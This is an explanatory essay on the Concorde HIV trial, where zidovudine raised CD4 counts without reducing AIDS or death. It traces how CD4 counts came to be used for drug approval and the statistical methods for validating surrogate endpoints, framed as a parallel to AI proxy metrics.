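# The Concorde HIV trial's failed CD4 surrogate and the testing of AI proxy metrics

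## What a surrogate endpoint is, and why HIV trials wanted one

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the clinical endpoint, which is the outcome that matters to patients, such as death, a stroke or the onset of a disease. Researchers usually choose a surrogate because they can obtain it sooner, and they assume that a treatment that improves the surrogate will also improve the clinical endpoint. This assumption sometimes fails. A prominent case is Concorde, a trial in Britain, Ireland and France of the drug zidovudine in people who had HIV but no symptoms. In 1994 its investigators reported that immediate treatment had raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, an important type of immune cell, with no detectable gain in survival or in time free of AIDS. People who evaluate AI systems make a similar assumption when they use a test score as a proxy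 metric, the general term for a substitute measure, for how a system will behave in use.

### HIV, CD4 cells and zidovudine

HIV infects and kills CD4 cells, the white blood cells that almost all of the immune system's learned responses depend on. The CD4 count is the number of these cells per microlitre of blood. After a brief illness in the first weeks, an infected person typically feels well for years while the count slowly falls. Eventually too few cells remain to hold off opportunistic infections, which a healthy body keeps in check.

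AIDS is the last stage of this process. Doctors in the 1980s diagnosed it from illnesses such as serious opportunistic infections, certain cancers, severe wasting or dementia. They used the term AIDS-related complex (ARC) for symptoms short of AIDS. *Concorde* (1994) lists prolonged fever with diarrhoea, marked weight loss and severe oral thrush among these symptoms. Current definitions of AIDS also include a CD4 count below 200, but Concorde's did not. If it had, a drug that raised the count would have automatically postponed some AIDS diagnoses.

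Zidovudine, also called AZT, was the first approved HIV drug. HIV carries its genes as RNA and must copy them into DNA before it can establish itself in a cell. A viral enzyme, reverse transcriptase, builds the DNA copy one unit at a time. Zidovudine resembles one of those units closely enough for the enzyme to add it to the chain, but no further unit can attach to it, so the copy is left unfinished.

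The evidence that this helped patients came from a trial reported in *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (Fischl et al., 1987). The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to zidovudine or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which. All the patients were seriously ill, with either advanced ARC or AIDS in the form of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a common opportunistic infection. Each patient was due to be treated for 24 weeks, but the trial ended early because the drug was so clearly working. By then, only 27 people had completed the full course. One of the 145 patients on zidovudine had died, compared with 19 of the 137 on placebo. Opportunistic infections had developed in 24 patients on zidovudine and 45 on placebo.

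CD4 counts rose too, though the rise did not last in the sickest patients. Those with AIDS began with an average count of 71. According to Wiki Journal Club's *AZT Trial*, a summary of the study, their counts were up 131% after four weeks but back to roughly the starting level by week 20. Patients with ARC kept their gains for longer. These results could encourage someone looking for a surrogate, since the drug had improved both CD4 counts and survival. But follow-up averaged about four months, which was too short to learn what happens to patients after the extra cells are gone.

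### Treating people who still felt well

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved zidovudine in March 1987 after a review of three and a half months, according to FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*. Since the drug kept very sick people alive, it seemed that it might do more good if people started it before they became sick. The 1987 trial could not settle this. Patients who began it with more than 100 CD4 cells did so well on placebo that the difference in survival at 24 weeks (100% on zidovudine against 91% on placebo) could easily have been chance.

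Testing the idea properly meant treating people without symptoms, whose disease progresses slowly. Concorde's planners expected 15% of untreated participants to develop ARC or AIDS within three years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third reduction in that rate, they planned to recruit 2,000 people and follow them for three years. With 1,000 people in each group, they could expect about 150 cases among the untreated and 100 among the treated. Deaths would be rarer, so a trial that counted only deaths would have needed many more people or many more years. In 1987 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) planned a trial of similar size, with 1,600 symptom-free people followed for three years, as Pink Sheet's *AZT Trial in Asymptomatic HIV-Positive Patients Is Underway at NIAID's ATEUs* reported at the time.

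A CD4 count, by contrast, can show a difference between two groups within weeks. In *Surrogate endpoints*, Ellenberg (1993) gave speed as the main reason for using such measures, along with others such as cost and ease of measurement. She also described a problem particular to diseases like AIDS. Doctors were already changing patients' treatment when their counts fell, so by the time deaths accumulated, the two groups in a trial might no longer be receiving very different treatment. Waiting for the clinical endpoint could therefore make a treatment's effect harder to see, as well as delay the result.

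Many people with AIDS did not have time to wait for a drug to complete human trials. Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, wrote that human testing usually took up to a year for initial safety, up to two years for a first look at effectiveness and one to three years for large trials. In 1988, ACT UP, a New York activist group with a drug development committee, proposed a "parallel track" that would give experimental drugs to people who could not join a trial and had no other treatment, while the trials went on. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, at first shared the usual scientific view that wider access would undermine the trials. Activists persuaded him that it need not do so if it was limited to people who could not join them, and he endorsed the idea in June 1989.

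The first large result in symptom-free people came two months later, well ahead of schedule. It came from ACTG 019, the three-year trial that NIAID had planned in 1987, which had by then grown to more than 3,200 volunteers. The trial compared a placebo with two doses of zidovudine. According to NIAID's *Results of Controlled Clinical Trials of Zidovudine in Early HIV Infection* (1989), the trial's safety monitoring board reviewed the data on 16 August 1989. Among people who had entered with fewer than 500 CD4 cells, those on either dose were progressing to AIDS or severe ARC at roughly half the rate of those on placebo. The board recommended that NIAID stop the placebo for that group. NIAID offered them the lower dose and continued the trial in people above 500.

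The full report, *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990), reports on 1,338 people with CD4 counts below 500, who were followed for an average of 55 weeks. AIDS developed in 33 of the 428 people on placebo, 11 of the 453 on the lower dose of zidovudine and 14 of the 457 on the higher dose. CD4 counts rose significantly on the drug.

This was evidence on a clinical endpoint, so ACTG 019 did not mistake CD4 counts for health. But it recorded 58 cases of AIDS over about a year, and its investigators wrote that only further study could show whether early treatment improved survival. A drug that postponed AIDS by some months and then stopped working would still look very effective at 55 weeks. The board had good reason to act, since people on placebo were falling ill at twice the rate, but once they were offered the drug, the trial could no longer show whether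 the benefit lasted. One endpoint, "advanced ARC", also depended partly on CD4 counts, though the AIDS figures did not. When the Concorde investigators reconstructed advanced ARC for comparison with ACTG 019, their definition required two consecutive counts below 200 as well as symptoms.

### How CD4 counts became grounds for approval

In September 1989, less than a month after the board's decision, the Institute of Medicine held a meeting on whether laboratory markers could be used to judge AIDS drugs. *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs*, in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, reported disagreement on the question. Fauci conceded that no marker had yet been shown to correlate with survival, but he thought common sense favoured the CD4 count. He reasoned that people with low counts develop AIDS and people with AIDS die sooner, so a drug that delays the fall in CD4 cells ought to lengthen life.

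Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, replied that a drug might raise the CD4 count and still do harm in some other way. He cited the recent case of encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Such heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death. But when researchers finally compared the drugs with a placebo, in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

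In her summary for the panel, Ellen Cooper, who headed FDA's antiviral division, said that no single marker was validated well enough to replace clinical endpoints in efficacy trials. She also asked whether a CD4 count means the same thing in a treated patient as in an untreated one. Fauci's reasoning holds only if it does, but most of what doctors knew about the count came from observing untreated patients.

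Two years later FDA approved didanosine (ddI) on CD4 evidence anyway. The drug blocks viral copying in much the same way as zidovudine, and its maker, Bristol-Myers Squibb, sought approval before the main trials had finished. FDA's commissioner, David Kessler (1991), told the agency's outside advisers that the application "pushes the envelope" of drug development and review. BioWorld reported that they voted 5 to 2 in favour but had misgivings and asked for a chance to rescind the decision when more data came in.

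FDA approved didanosine in October 1991 for patients who could not tolerate zidovudine or for whom it had failed. Usdin, reporting for the same publication, wrote that FDA had relied on early-stage studies in which the decline in CD4 counts had reversed. FDA had long approved blood pressure drugs because they lowered blood pressure, so Usdin overstated the case when he called this the first approval based on surrogate markers. But trials of those drugs had already shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks. The didanosine approval was new because it relied on a surrogate that nobody had yet validated in this way, with the company agreeing to withdraw the drug if later trials were disappointing.

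In this case they did not. The following April, the advisers judged that a trial called ACTG 116B/117 had confirmed the approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers Squibb's Videx (ddI) Receives Expanded Indication but Is Still Second-Line Therapy*. A third drug, zalcitabine, was approved in June 1992 for use with zidovudine, on thinner evidence. Informa's *Roche's Hivid (ddC) Additional Data at Least 6-12 Months from Review* quotes Kessler describing this evidence as two small studies with fewer than 100 patients in total, whose CD4 counts had risen by about 100 and seemed to stay up for at least several months.

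In December 1992 FDA turned this practice into a regulation, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992). It covers drugs that treat serious or life-threatening illnesses and offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatment. FDA may approve such a drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. If the link between the surrogate and the benefit is still uncertain, the company must then run proper trials to verify the benefit. FDA can withdraw the drug quickly if those trials fail or the company does not carry them out diligently.

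One critic of the draft objected that it "allows belief rather than evidence" to decide whether a drug works. FDA answered that companies would still need well-controlled studies showing an effect on the surrogate, and that the agency would have to judge this effect important enough to outweigh the drug's risks. The rule's preamble cites the heart-drug trial and acknowledges that the surrogate may not be causally related to the outcome, or that the drug may have less benefit and more harm than expected. The critic seems right about the logic, since the step from surrogate to benefit is a judgement at the time of approval, and the scheme's reliability depends on the trials that come afterwards. The rule took effect in January 1993, three months before Concorde's first results appeared.

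### Predicting the patient and predicting the treatment

Much of the argument about CD4 counts depended on the difference between a prognostic marker and a surrogate endpoint. A prognostic marker predicts how a patient will fare, whether or not changing the marker would change the outcome. A measure can serve as a surrogate endpoint only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint. Fleming returned to this distinction in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), using Robert Temple's definition of a clinical endpoint as "a direct measure of how a patient functions, feels, and survives". In HIV trials, the clinical endpoint was AIDS or death.

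Fleming's example concerned pregnant women with HIV. The lower a mother's CD4 count, the more likely she is to pass the virus to her baby, so the count is a good prognostic marker for transmission. Fleming said that raising the count towards normal with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy makes no difference to transmission, because the count is not part of the mechanism by which the virus reaches the child. A plausible explanation is that a low count and a high risk both reflect an advanced infection, which extra CD4 cells do not undo. The published summary of his talk cites no trial for this claim, so it is safer to treat the example as an illustration than as a finding. The general point does not depend on the claim, because the correlation among untreated mothers could exist whether raising the count helped a great deal or not at all.

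CD4 counts were a more plausible surrogate when the outcome was the patient's own illness. Losing these cells is a large part of how HIV makes people sick, so the count lies on the path from virus to AIDS. A drug could still raise the count without preventing illness, because the disease may also do damage that the count does not register, the drug may have harmful effects of its own, or the rise may be too small or too brief to protect anyone. A drug can also work without changing the surrogate. In children with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, gamma-interferon reduced serious infections by 70%. Researchers had considered using a laboratory measure as the endpoint, and they would have rejected the drug if they had relied on it, because the measure did not change.

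Ellenberg added that a surrogate may work for one class of treatments but fail for treatments that act by a different mechanism. Evidence about a surrogate therefore applies only to an intervention class, the set of similar treatments for which researchers have checked it. Within that class, researchers need to test whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, which requires trials that measure both.

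## Measuring proxy and outcome together: the Concorde trial

Concorde's investigators recorded CD4 counts and clinical endpoints in the same people, so they could compare zidovudine's effects on the two. Between October 1988 and October 1991, 74 clinics enrolled 1,749 people. The 877 in the immediate group took zidovudine from the start, at 250 mg four times a day. The 872 in the deferred group took matching placebo capsules and were to begin zidovudine only when they developed ARC or AIDS. Median follow-up was 3.3 years.

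Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which capsules. Zidovudine enlarges red blood cells, so a routine blood test could have revealed who was taking it. Clinics therefore withheld that measurement from the treating doctors, and the investigators used it to check that people were taking their capsules. After 12 weeks, 85% of those tested in the immediate group had clearly enlarged cells, compared with 0.9% in the deferred group.

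The trial's plan changed in October 1989, after the early result of ACTG 019. Doctors could now offer zidovudine to symptom-free patients whose CD4 count had been below 500 twice in a row, if they judged it necessary. From then on, Concorde mainly compared starting zidovudine at once with waiting, rather than the drug with no drug. By the end, 418 people in the deferred group had started zidovudine, most after a long wait. Before developing ARC or AIDS, the immediate group spent 81% of its time on the drug and the deferred group 16%.

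The investigators analysed all patients in their randomly assigned groups, regardless of what they later took. Patients were more likely to stop zidovudine as their disease advanced, so analysing only those who kept taking their capsules would have left out many who were getting worse and might have made the drug look more effective than it was.

### More CD4 cells, no fewer deaths

By the end of 1992, 347 participants had developed AIDS or died. According to the Concorde Coordinating Committee, this was more than in all other published trials combined in symptom-free or mildly ill people. The main results were as follows.

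| Measure | Immediate (877 people) | Deferred (872 people) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in CD4 count at 3 months | +20 | −9 | Difference 29 (95% interval 16 to 42), p < 0.0001 |
| Estimated survival at 3 years | 92% | 94% | p = 0.13 |
| Deaths | 96 | 76 | Risk ratio 1.26 (0.93 to 1.70) |
| AIDS or death | 176 | 171 | Risk ratio 1.01 (0.82 to 1.24), p = 0.94 |
| ARC, AIDS or death | 267 | 284 | p = 0.18 |

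The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two policies were equivalent. By that standard, the CD4 difference was almost certainly not due to chance. The gap of about 30 cells lasted at least three years but did not keep growing. In the first six months, counts rose by 47 cells a year in the immediate group and fell by 49 a year in the deferred group. In the next six months, they fell faster in the immediate group (100 a year against 64), and in the second year they fell by between 50 and 60 a year in both groups.

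The immediate group had 20 more deaths, but this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from slightly fewer deaths on immediate treatment to 70% more. The investigators also judged 22 of the deaths, including overdoses, cancers and road accidents, unlikely to be related to HIV or the drug, and 15 of these were in the immediate group. Excluding them leaves 81 deaths in the immediate group and 69 in the deferred group (p = 0.34). When the preliminary results came out, Connor (1993), in *Shares tumble after trial of Aids drug*, quoted Richard Peto, an Oxford expert on clinical trials, as saying that patients did seem to do better if they delayed treatment until symptoms appeared. The mortality figures were not strong enough to support that conclusion. The HIV Trialists' Collaborative Group (1999), in *Zidovudine, didanosine, and zalcitabine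 in the treatment of HIV infection*, later pooled the records of 7,722 people from all nine trials of immediate against deferred zidovudine. The death rate ratio was 1.04, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.15, so Concorde's excess was probably mostly chance.

A null result has little value unless the trial could have detected a worthwhile benefit. The committee calculated that Concorde was unlikely to have missed a 22% reduction in AIDS or death, or a reduction of more than 9% in deaths. Smaller benefits remain possible.

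### What a CD4 endpoint would have shown

The investigators would have concluded that early treatment worked if they had used CD4 counts as the endpoint. They measured how long each person's count took to fall to 350, to 200 or to half its starting value, and each of these declines took significantly longer in the immediate group. The committee acknowledged that it might have stopped the trial early with a false positive if it had relied on such analyses.

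In a similar case, researchers in Europe and Australia gave zidovudine or a placebo to people with CD4 counts above 400. They had planned to use AIDS or advanced ARC as the endpoint, but changed it to include milder symptoms and two counts below 350. They ended the trial at its first interim analysis because progression to the new endpoint was 44% less frequent on the drug. Only 16 of the 984 participants had developed AIDS or severe ARC. When the Concorde Coordinating Committee reanalysed its own data with similar entry criteria and added a count below 350 to its endpoints, it also found a highly significant benefit, largely because of zidovudine's effect on the counts.

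It is harder to say whether Concorde really would have stopped. An independent committee reviewed the data every four to six months, and the protocol called for it to report any "clear evidence" of benefit but did not define the term. Armitage (1999), a member of the committee, later wrote in *Data and safety monitoring in the Concorde and Alpha trials* that early survival figures and trends in surrogate markers were difficult to interpret.

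A possible compromise is to keep AIDS and death as endpoints and add only very low CD4 counts. *Markers of HIV infection in the Concorde trial* (1998) tested several versions of this. Adding counts below 50 or below 25 gave estimates close to those for AIDS or death alone, but contributed very few extra events, so a trial would gain little speed. Thresholds of 100 or more contributed more events and would have made the trial faster, but they overestimated the benefit of immediate treatment, as did falls in CD4 count of 25% or more.

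The CD4 count was still a good prognostic marker in the same data. A person's starting count helped predict disease, and the prediction improved when the investigators added the changes in the count and in another blood marker over the first 12 weeks. Only the comparison between the randomised groups shows that the count failed as a surrogate.

Wellcome, the drug's manufacturer, came to accept part of this. In June 1993 the Pink Sheet quoted its American arm, Burroughs Wellcome, as calling the CD4 count a strong indicator of deterioration but "a less precise marker of a drug's efficacy". The company expected measures of the virus itself to become more widely used.

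### An early benefit that did not last

Zidovudine seemed to help at first. During the first year, fewer people in the immediate group developed ARC or AIDS or died (p = 0.003). The estimated risk was 23% lower at one year and 15% lower at 18 months, with no sign of further benefit after the first year. Most of the early difference came from fewer cases of ARC.

This helps to reconcile Concorde with ACTG 019. The investigators examined 55-week outcomes for the Concorde participants who would have qualified for the American trial. Of the 505 in the immediate group, 24 had developed advanced ARC or AIDS or died, compared with 37 of the 509 in the deferred group. The difference was in the same direction as the American result, although it could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Over the full follow-up, the risk ratio for these participants was 1.04. The early benefit looks real because, in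 the pooled trials, immediate treatment halved the rate of progression to AIDS or death in the first year. After one year, 98% of the immediate group and 96% of the deferred group were alive without AIDS. After six years, the figure was 54% in both groups.

Part of Concorde's first-year difference may have come from how doctors diagnosed ARC. Its milder signs, such as oral thrush and hairy leucoplakia (white patches, usually on the tongue), are hard to grade, and the investigators had to reclassify cases because clinics had interpreted the definitions differently. Doctors did not know which capsules a patient was taking, but they did know the patient's CD4 count. The committee suspected that doctors were more likely to diagnose ARC when the count was low. Since zidovudine raised the count, this would have led to fewer ARC diagnoses in the immediate group even if its members were just as ill.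 To the extent that this happened, ARC diagnoses were not an independent check on CD4 count as a proxy.

The counts also influenced people's care. From October 1989 doctors in the trial could prescribe drugs to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, and guidelines recommended starting them when the count fell to about 200. People on zidovudine reached that level later, so they started the preventive drugs later. Before ARC or AIDS, people in the immediate group started them at a 22% lower rate, and most of this difference disappeared when the investigators adjusted for CD4 count. If the extra cells gave no real protection, zidovudine was delaying a protective treatment. This would have made zidovudine look worse, whereas a greater readiness to diagnose ARC at low counts would have made it look better. The committee regarded the delay as a fair part of the comparison because it would also happen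 in ordinary practice. A later reanalysis that corrected for the delay gave much the same results.

### The objection that both groups took the drug

In April 1993, the day after the preliminary results appeared, Wellcome's research director, Trevor Jones, told Connor that the conclusion was "misleading" because placebo patients who switched to zidovudine had diluted the results. Investors had just cut the company's value by almost £500 million, and its representatives on the Coordinating Committee later declined to endorse the final report. Wellcome had a financial stake in the result, but its objection is reasonable, because Ellenberg described the same problem in AIDS trials generally.

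In reply, the Concorde Coordinating Committee pointed out that the deferred group had taken little zidovudine before falling ill, and had started it late. Among those who started before ARC or AIDS, 82% did so at a CD4 count of 300 or less. If the drug's benefit depends on how long people take it, so little treatment could not have hidden much of a difference between the groups. If it depends on starting before the disease passes some critical point, a few late months of treatment might have given the deferred group the same benefit. The committee accepted that it could have missed a difference of this kind. But in that case the critical point is probably below 300 cells, leaving little reason to start earlier.

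Dilution affected the CD4 comparison too, but the gap in counts was still clear. This does not fully answer Wellcome's objection, because a trial can detect a small shift in an average count much more easily than a small change in the number of deaths.

Statisticians later estimated what would have happened if nobody in the deferred group had taken zidovudine before ARC or AIDS. Doctors had mostly switched patients whose counts were falling and who were likely to do badly anyway, so comparing people who switched with people who did not would have been misleading. The method in *Randomization-based methods for correcting for treatment changes* compares the original randomized groups instead. It assumes that zidovudine lengthens or shortens the time to illness by some factor. For any factor, the statisticians can calculate when each person would have fallen ill without the drug. Because people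 were assigned to the groups at random, these untreated times should be about the same in both, and the factor that makes them match is the best estimate of the drug's effect.

| Endpoint | Risk ratio as first analysed | Risk ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, AIDS or death | 0.89 (0.75 to 1.05) | 0.79 (0.57 to 1.11) |
| AIDS or death | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.24) | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Death | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.70) | 1.37 (0.91 to 2.08) |

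Wellcome was right that switching had probably diluted the differences. But correcting for it increased both the apparent harm and the apparent benefit, and left the estimate for AIDS or death unchanged. All three results remained compatible with chance.

### The same pattern in a second trial

When NIAID stopped the placebo for most people in ACTG 019, it continued the trial in those with CD4 counts of 500 or more. The results appeared in *A comparison of immediate with deferred zidovudine therapy for asymptomatic HIV-infected adults* (1995). Each of the 1,637 participants took a placebo, 500 mg of zidovudine a day or 1,500 mg a day. From 1989, people on placebo could start the lower dose when their count fell below 500. Median follow-up was nearly five years, longer than in Concorde.

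CD4 counts fell more slowly in both groups that had started the drug immediately (p < 0.001). AIDS or death occurred in 81 people in the deferred group, 81 on the lower dose and 74 on the higher dose, with 51, 47 and 46 deaths respectively. None of the clinical differences was significant, though deaths were slightly less common with immediate treatment, the reverse of Concorde. The trial shares Concorde's weakness, because the deferred group also took zidovudine eventually. But it was a separate trial with healthier participants and, in one group, half of Concorde's daily dose, which makes it hard to attribute Concorde's result to its particular clinics or dosing.

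### Why the extra cells did not help

In a 1996 review, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Thomas Fleming and the biostatistician David DeMets described four causal routes by which a surrogate can fail:

- The surrogate is not on the path by which the disease causes the outcome, so changing it makes no difference.
- The disease causes the outcome by several paths, and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate.
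- The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate does not respond to the treatment's effect.
- The treatment has other effects, good or bad, that have nothing to do with the disease process.

A treatment that works without changing the surrogate can look useless if judged by the surrogate alone, as gamma-interferon would have in chronic granulomatous disease. This does not explain the Concorde result, where treatment raised CD4 counts without a corresponding clinical benefit.

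Side effects are a better candidate. Adverse events, mostly nausea, headaches or malaise, led 99 people in the immediate group to stop their capsules, against 38 in the deferred group. By three years about 8% of the immediate group had developed anaemia, compared with 2% of the deferred group. But life-threatening reactions were rare. The investigators identified six that the drug might have caused, one of them in a patient taking placebo. Toxicity on this scale could have offset a small gain in survival, but it does not explain why AIDS was no less common in the immediate group.

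The committee's first suggestion was that zidovudine might move poorly functioning CD4 cells into the bloodstream. Only a small fraction of the body's CD4 cells are in the blood at any time, so a blood test can show a rise when the total has not changed. The surrogate would then be off the causal path, because the cells the drug added to the blood would not protect people from AIDS, even though CD4 cells in general do. AIDS activists favoured this explanation in a 1994 Treatment Action Group newsletter, *Study After Study, Antiretroviral Analyses Confound More Than They Clarify*, because counts rose within two or three weeks, which seemed too fast for an immune system to recover. The timing is suggestive, but neither the newsletter nor the Concorde report had tissue measurements to support this explanation.

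Concorde offers no direct evidence on whether HIV was also doing damage that the CD4 count missed.

The committee also suggested that the rise was too small and brief to matter, which does not require any of the four routes. Even if CD4 cells were on the causal path and the extra ones worked normally, 30 cells is only about half a year's decline at the rate these patients were losing them. Viral resistance would explain why the drug achieved no more than that, because HIV mutates quickly and variants that zidovudine cannot block take over. Mark Jacobson, an AIDS researcher in San Francisco, told BioWorld in 1993 that zidovudine generally improved counts for about a year, and that doctors changed the treatment as the virus became resistant.

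Concorde's results fit that account fairly well, since both the rise in counts and the clinical benefit came early. The evidence on resistance was mixed. Concorde's clinics had stored samples to test for it, but the 1994 report contains no results from those samples. Treatment Action Group cited ACTG 116B/117, the trial that had confirmed didanosine's approval. In that trial, resistance at the outset did not explain why patients did better after switching from zidovudine. About a quarter of those who developed a well-known resistance mutation also continued to do well.

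Trials of stronger treatment better support the explanation that zidovudine's effect was weak and short-lived. The HIV Trialists' Collaborative Group found that, compared with zidovudine alone, adding didanosine reduced deaths by 28% and adding zalcitabine reduced them by 13%. Many of these patients were sicker than Concorde's, so the comparison is indirect. The results suggest that attacking the virus was a sound approach but that zidovudine alone did not suppress it enough. They do not rule out that some of the extra CD4 cells in Concorde had moved into the blood from elsewhere in the body.

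## Testing whether a proxy predicts treatment effects: CD4 count and viral load

In the Concorde trial, treatment raised CD4 counts without reducing AIDS. One trial cannot show how often that happens, or whether a larger rise would have helped. Statisticians had already begun to work out what evidence would justify using a surrogate. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a surrogate and conditions for checking whether a measure meets it. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) restated and extended them.

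### Prentice's criteria

Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the clinical endpoint. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the clinical endpoint, and write f(T | Z) for the distribution of T among people on a given treatment. The definition requires that the treatment does not affect the surrogate if and only if it does not affect the endpoint, which means f(S | Z) = f(S) exactly when f(T | Z) = f(T).

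To check this with trial data, researchers test four conditions:

- The treatment affects the clinical endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The surrogate predicts the clinical endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells us nothing more about the clinical endpoint: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The last condition, individual-level surrogacy, is the most demanding. It requires two patients with the same CD4 count to have the same risk of AIDS, even if one takes zidovudine and the other takes a placebo. Ellen Cooper had raised much the same issue in 1989.

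Even a surrogate that captures the full effect of treatment may not meet the definition. Buyse and Molenberghs proved that the conditions guarantee the definition when the surrogate has only two values, and gave a counterexample with three. For example, people in two groups of 500 might have a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of the outcome, depending on whether the surrogate is low, middling or high. If the treatment moves 200 people out of the middle category, half of them down and half up, the surrogate changes a great deal, but 280 people in each group have the outcome. A CD4 count can take hundreds of values, so a drug that helped some patients and harmed others could produce this pattern.

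Concorde cannot meet the conditions, because its investigators found no effect on AIDS or death for the CD4 count to account for. The trial also bears on the definition itself, because they detected an effect on CD4 counts but not on AIDS or death. However, the definition concerns true effects rather than test results, so there would be no contradiction if the treatment had a real benefit too small for Concorde to detect.

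### The proportion of the effect explained

Individual-level surrogacy is awkward to test because researchers have to show that no treatment effect remains after they adjust for the surrogate. A small trial will usually fail to find a remaining effect whether or not one exists, so it will tend to pass a bad surrogate. In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested estimating how much of the effect the surrogate explains:

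PE = (β − β_S) / β

Here β is the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint and β_S is the effect that remains after adjustment for the surrogate. Both are usually log odds ratios or log hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups have an event. PE is 1 if no effect remains after adjustment and 0 if adjustment leaves the effect unchanged. Freedman and his colleagues wanted the lower confidence limit for PE to exceed a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

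Buyse and Molenberghs tried this on a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. They asked whether losing two lines on an eye chart by six months could stand in for losing three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful, and about equally so on both measures (odds ratios of 2.01 and 1.93). Patients who had lost two lines at six months had about 19 times the odds of losing three by one year. These results made the six-month measure look like a very promising surrogate, yet the estimated PE was 45%, with a confidence interval from −30% to 435%. Ten times as many patients with the same results would have narrowed the interval to between 22% and 75%.

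Dividing by β causes this problem, which is worst when β is close to zero. In Concorde the risk ratio for AIDS or death was 1.01, whose logarithm is about 0.01. Suppose, for illustration, that adjusting for CD4 counts raised the ratio to 1.10. The CD4 count would then explain about −860% of the effect, which is meaningless. If a few patients had fared differently, so that the ratios were 0.99 and 1.08, the result would be about 870%, which is also meaningless.

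Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, pointed out that the proportion of a treatment effect explained by a marker supports only weak conclusions unless the clinical effect is about four times its standard error. Few trials reach that ratio, because monitoring boards tend to stop them once the benefit is clear. The method also can't use a trial with a large effect on the marker and a precisely measured clinical effect near zero, though such a trial would be the strongest evidence against a surrogate.

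### Why one level does not imply the other

Daniels and Hughes compared trials instead of patients, asking whether treatments that produce larger gains in CD4 count also produce larger reductions in AIDS and death. This is a test of trial-level surrogacy, and a trial like Concorde can be added to it as another data point.

A surrogate can pass at the individual level and still fail across trials. If one drug acts entirely through CD4 cells, the count will capture its whole effect, but the next drug may raise the count equally and also damage the liver. A surrogate can mislead even when it is known to protect people. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) discusses an invented example in which a treatment acts only through the surrogate and the surrogate is beneficial on average, yet the treatment is harmful. In 70% of patients,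 the treatment raises the chance of a good surrogate value from 2% to 99%, but these patients do well regardless. The other 30% depend heavily on the surrogate, and the treatment lowers their chance of a good value from 98% to 79%. Overall, good surrogate values become 62 percentage points more common and good outcomes 5 points less common. Fauci argued for the CD4 count in 1989 on similar grounds, and the example shows that this form of argument is invalid, although nothing suggests that zidovudine behaved in this way.

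A marker can also be a poor surrogate at the individual level and still predict treatment effects. Suppose that every drug in a class produces a fifth of its effect on the disease through CD4 cells and the rest by some other route. The count would be a very poor individual-level surrogate, but Daniels and Hughes noted that a drug's effect on the count would still predict its effect on the disease, because the fraction is constant. Measurement error is also a bigger problem at the individual level, since one person's CD4 count varies between blood tests, which weakens its apparent link with that person's outcome. Much of this noise averages out in a comparison of groups.

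### CD4 counts across the HIV trials

Thomas Fleming made an early comparison of treatment effects on CD4 counts and on clinical outcomes across 16 HIV trials. Eight had shown a benefit on AIDS or death, and CD4 counts had improved in seven of them. But counts had also improved in six of the eight trials without a clinical benefit. Of the 13 trials with a favourable CD4 result, seven (54%) therefore showed a clinical benefit, compared with 50% of all 16 trials. An unfavourable result was more informative, since only one of those three trials showed a benefit, but three trials are very few.

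The tally makes the CD4 count look nearly worthless, partly because it records only whether each result was significant. A gap of 10 cells and a gap of 70 can count as the same finding, and a trial too small to detect a benefit counts as showing none.

Daniels and Hughes used the sizes of the effects. They took 15 trials run by the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the American network behind ACTG 019, which gave 24 comparisons between treatments. For each comparison they related the difference in CD4 change at six months to the hazard ratio for AIDS or death over two years. Their model was

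θ = α + βγ + error,

where γ is the true difference in CD4 change, θ is the logarithm of the true hazard ratio, and the error has variance τ². (This β is the slope across trials, not the treatment effect in the formula for PE.) A useful surrogate needs a slope different from zero. A good one also needs α near zero, so that no effect on CD4 count means no effect on disease, and a small τ², so that the predictions are precise.

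The CD4 count predicted treatment effects fairly well. Each additional cell of difference lowered the log hazard ratio by about 0.009. The evidence for a slope was very strong, and the intercept was compatible with zero. When the two statisticians left out each comparison in turn and predicted it from the others, all 24 results fell within their 95% prediction intervals, though many of those intervals were wide. They concluded that a measured gap of about 30 or 40 cells was needed before one could be reasonably confident of any clinical benefit, which was more than most of the trials had produced.

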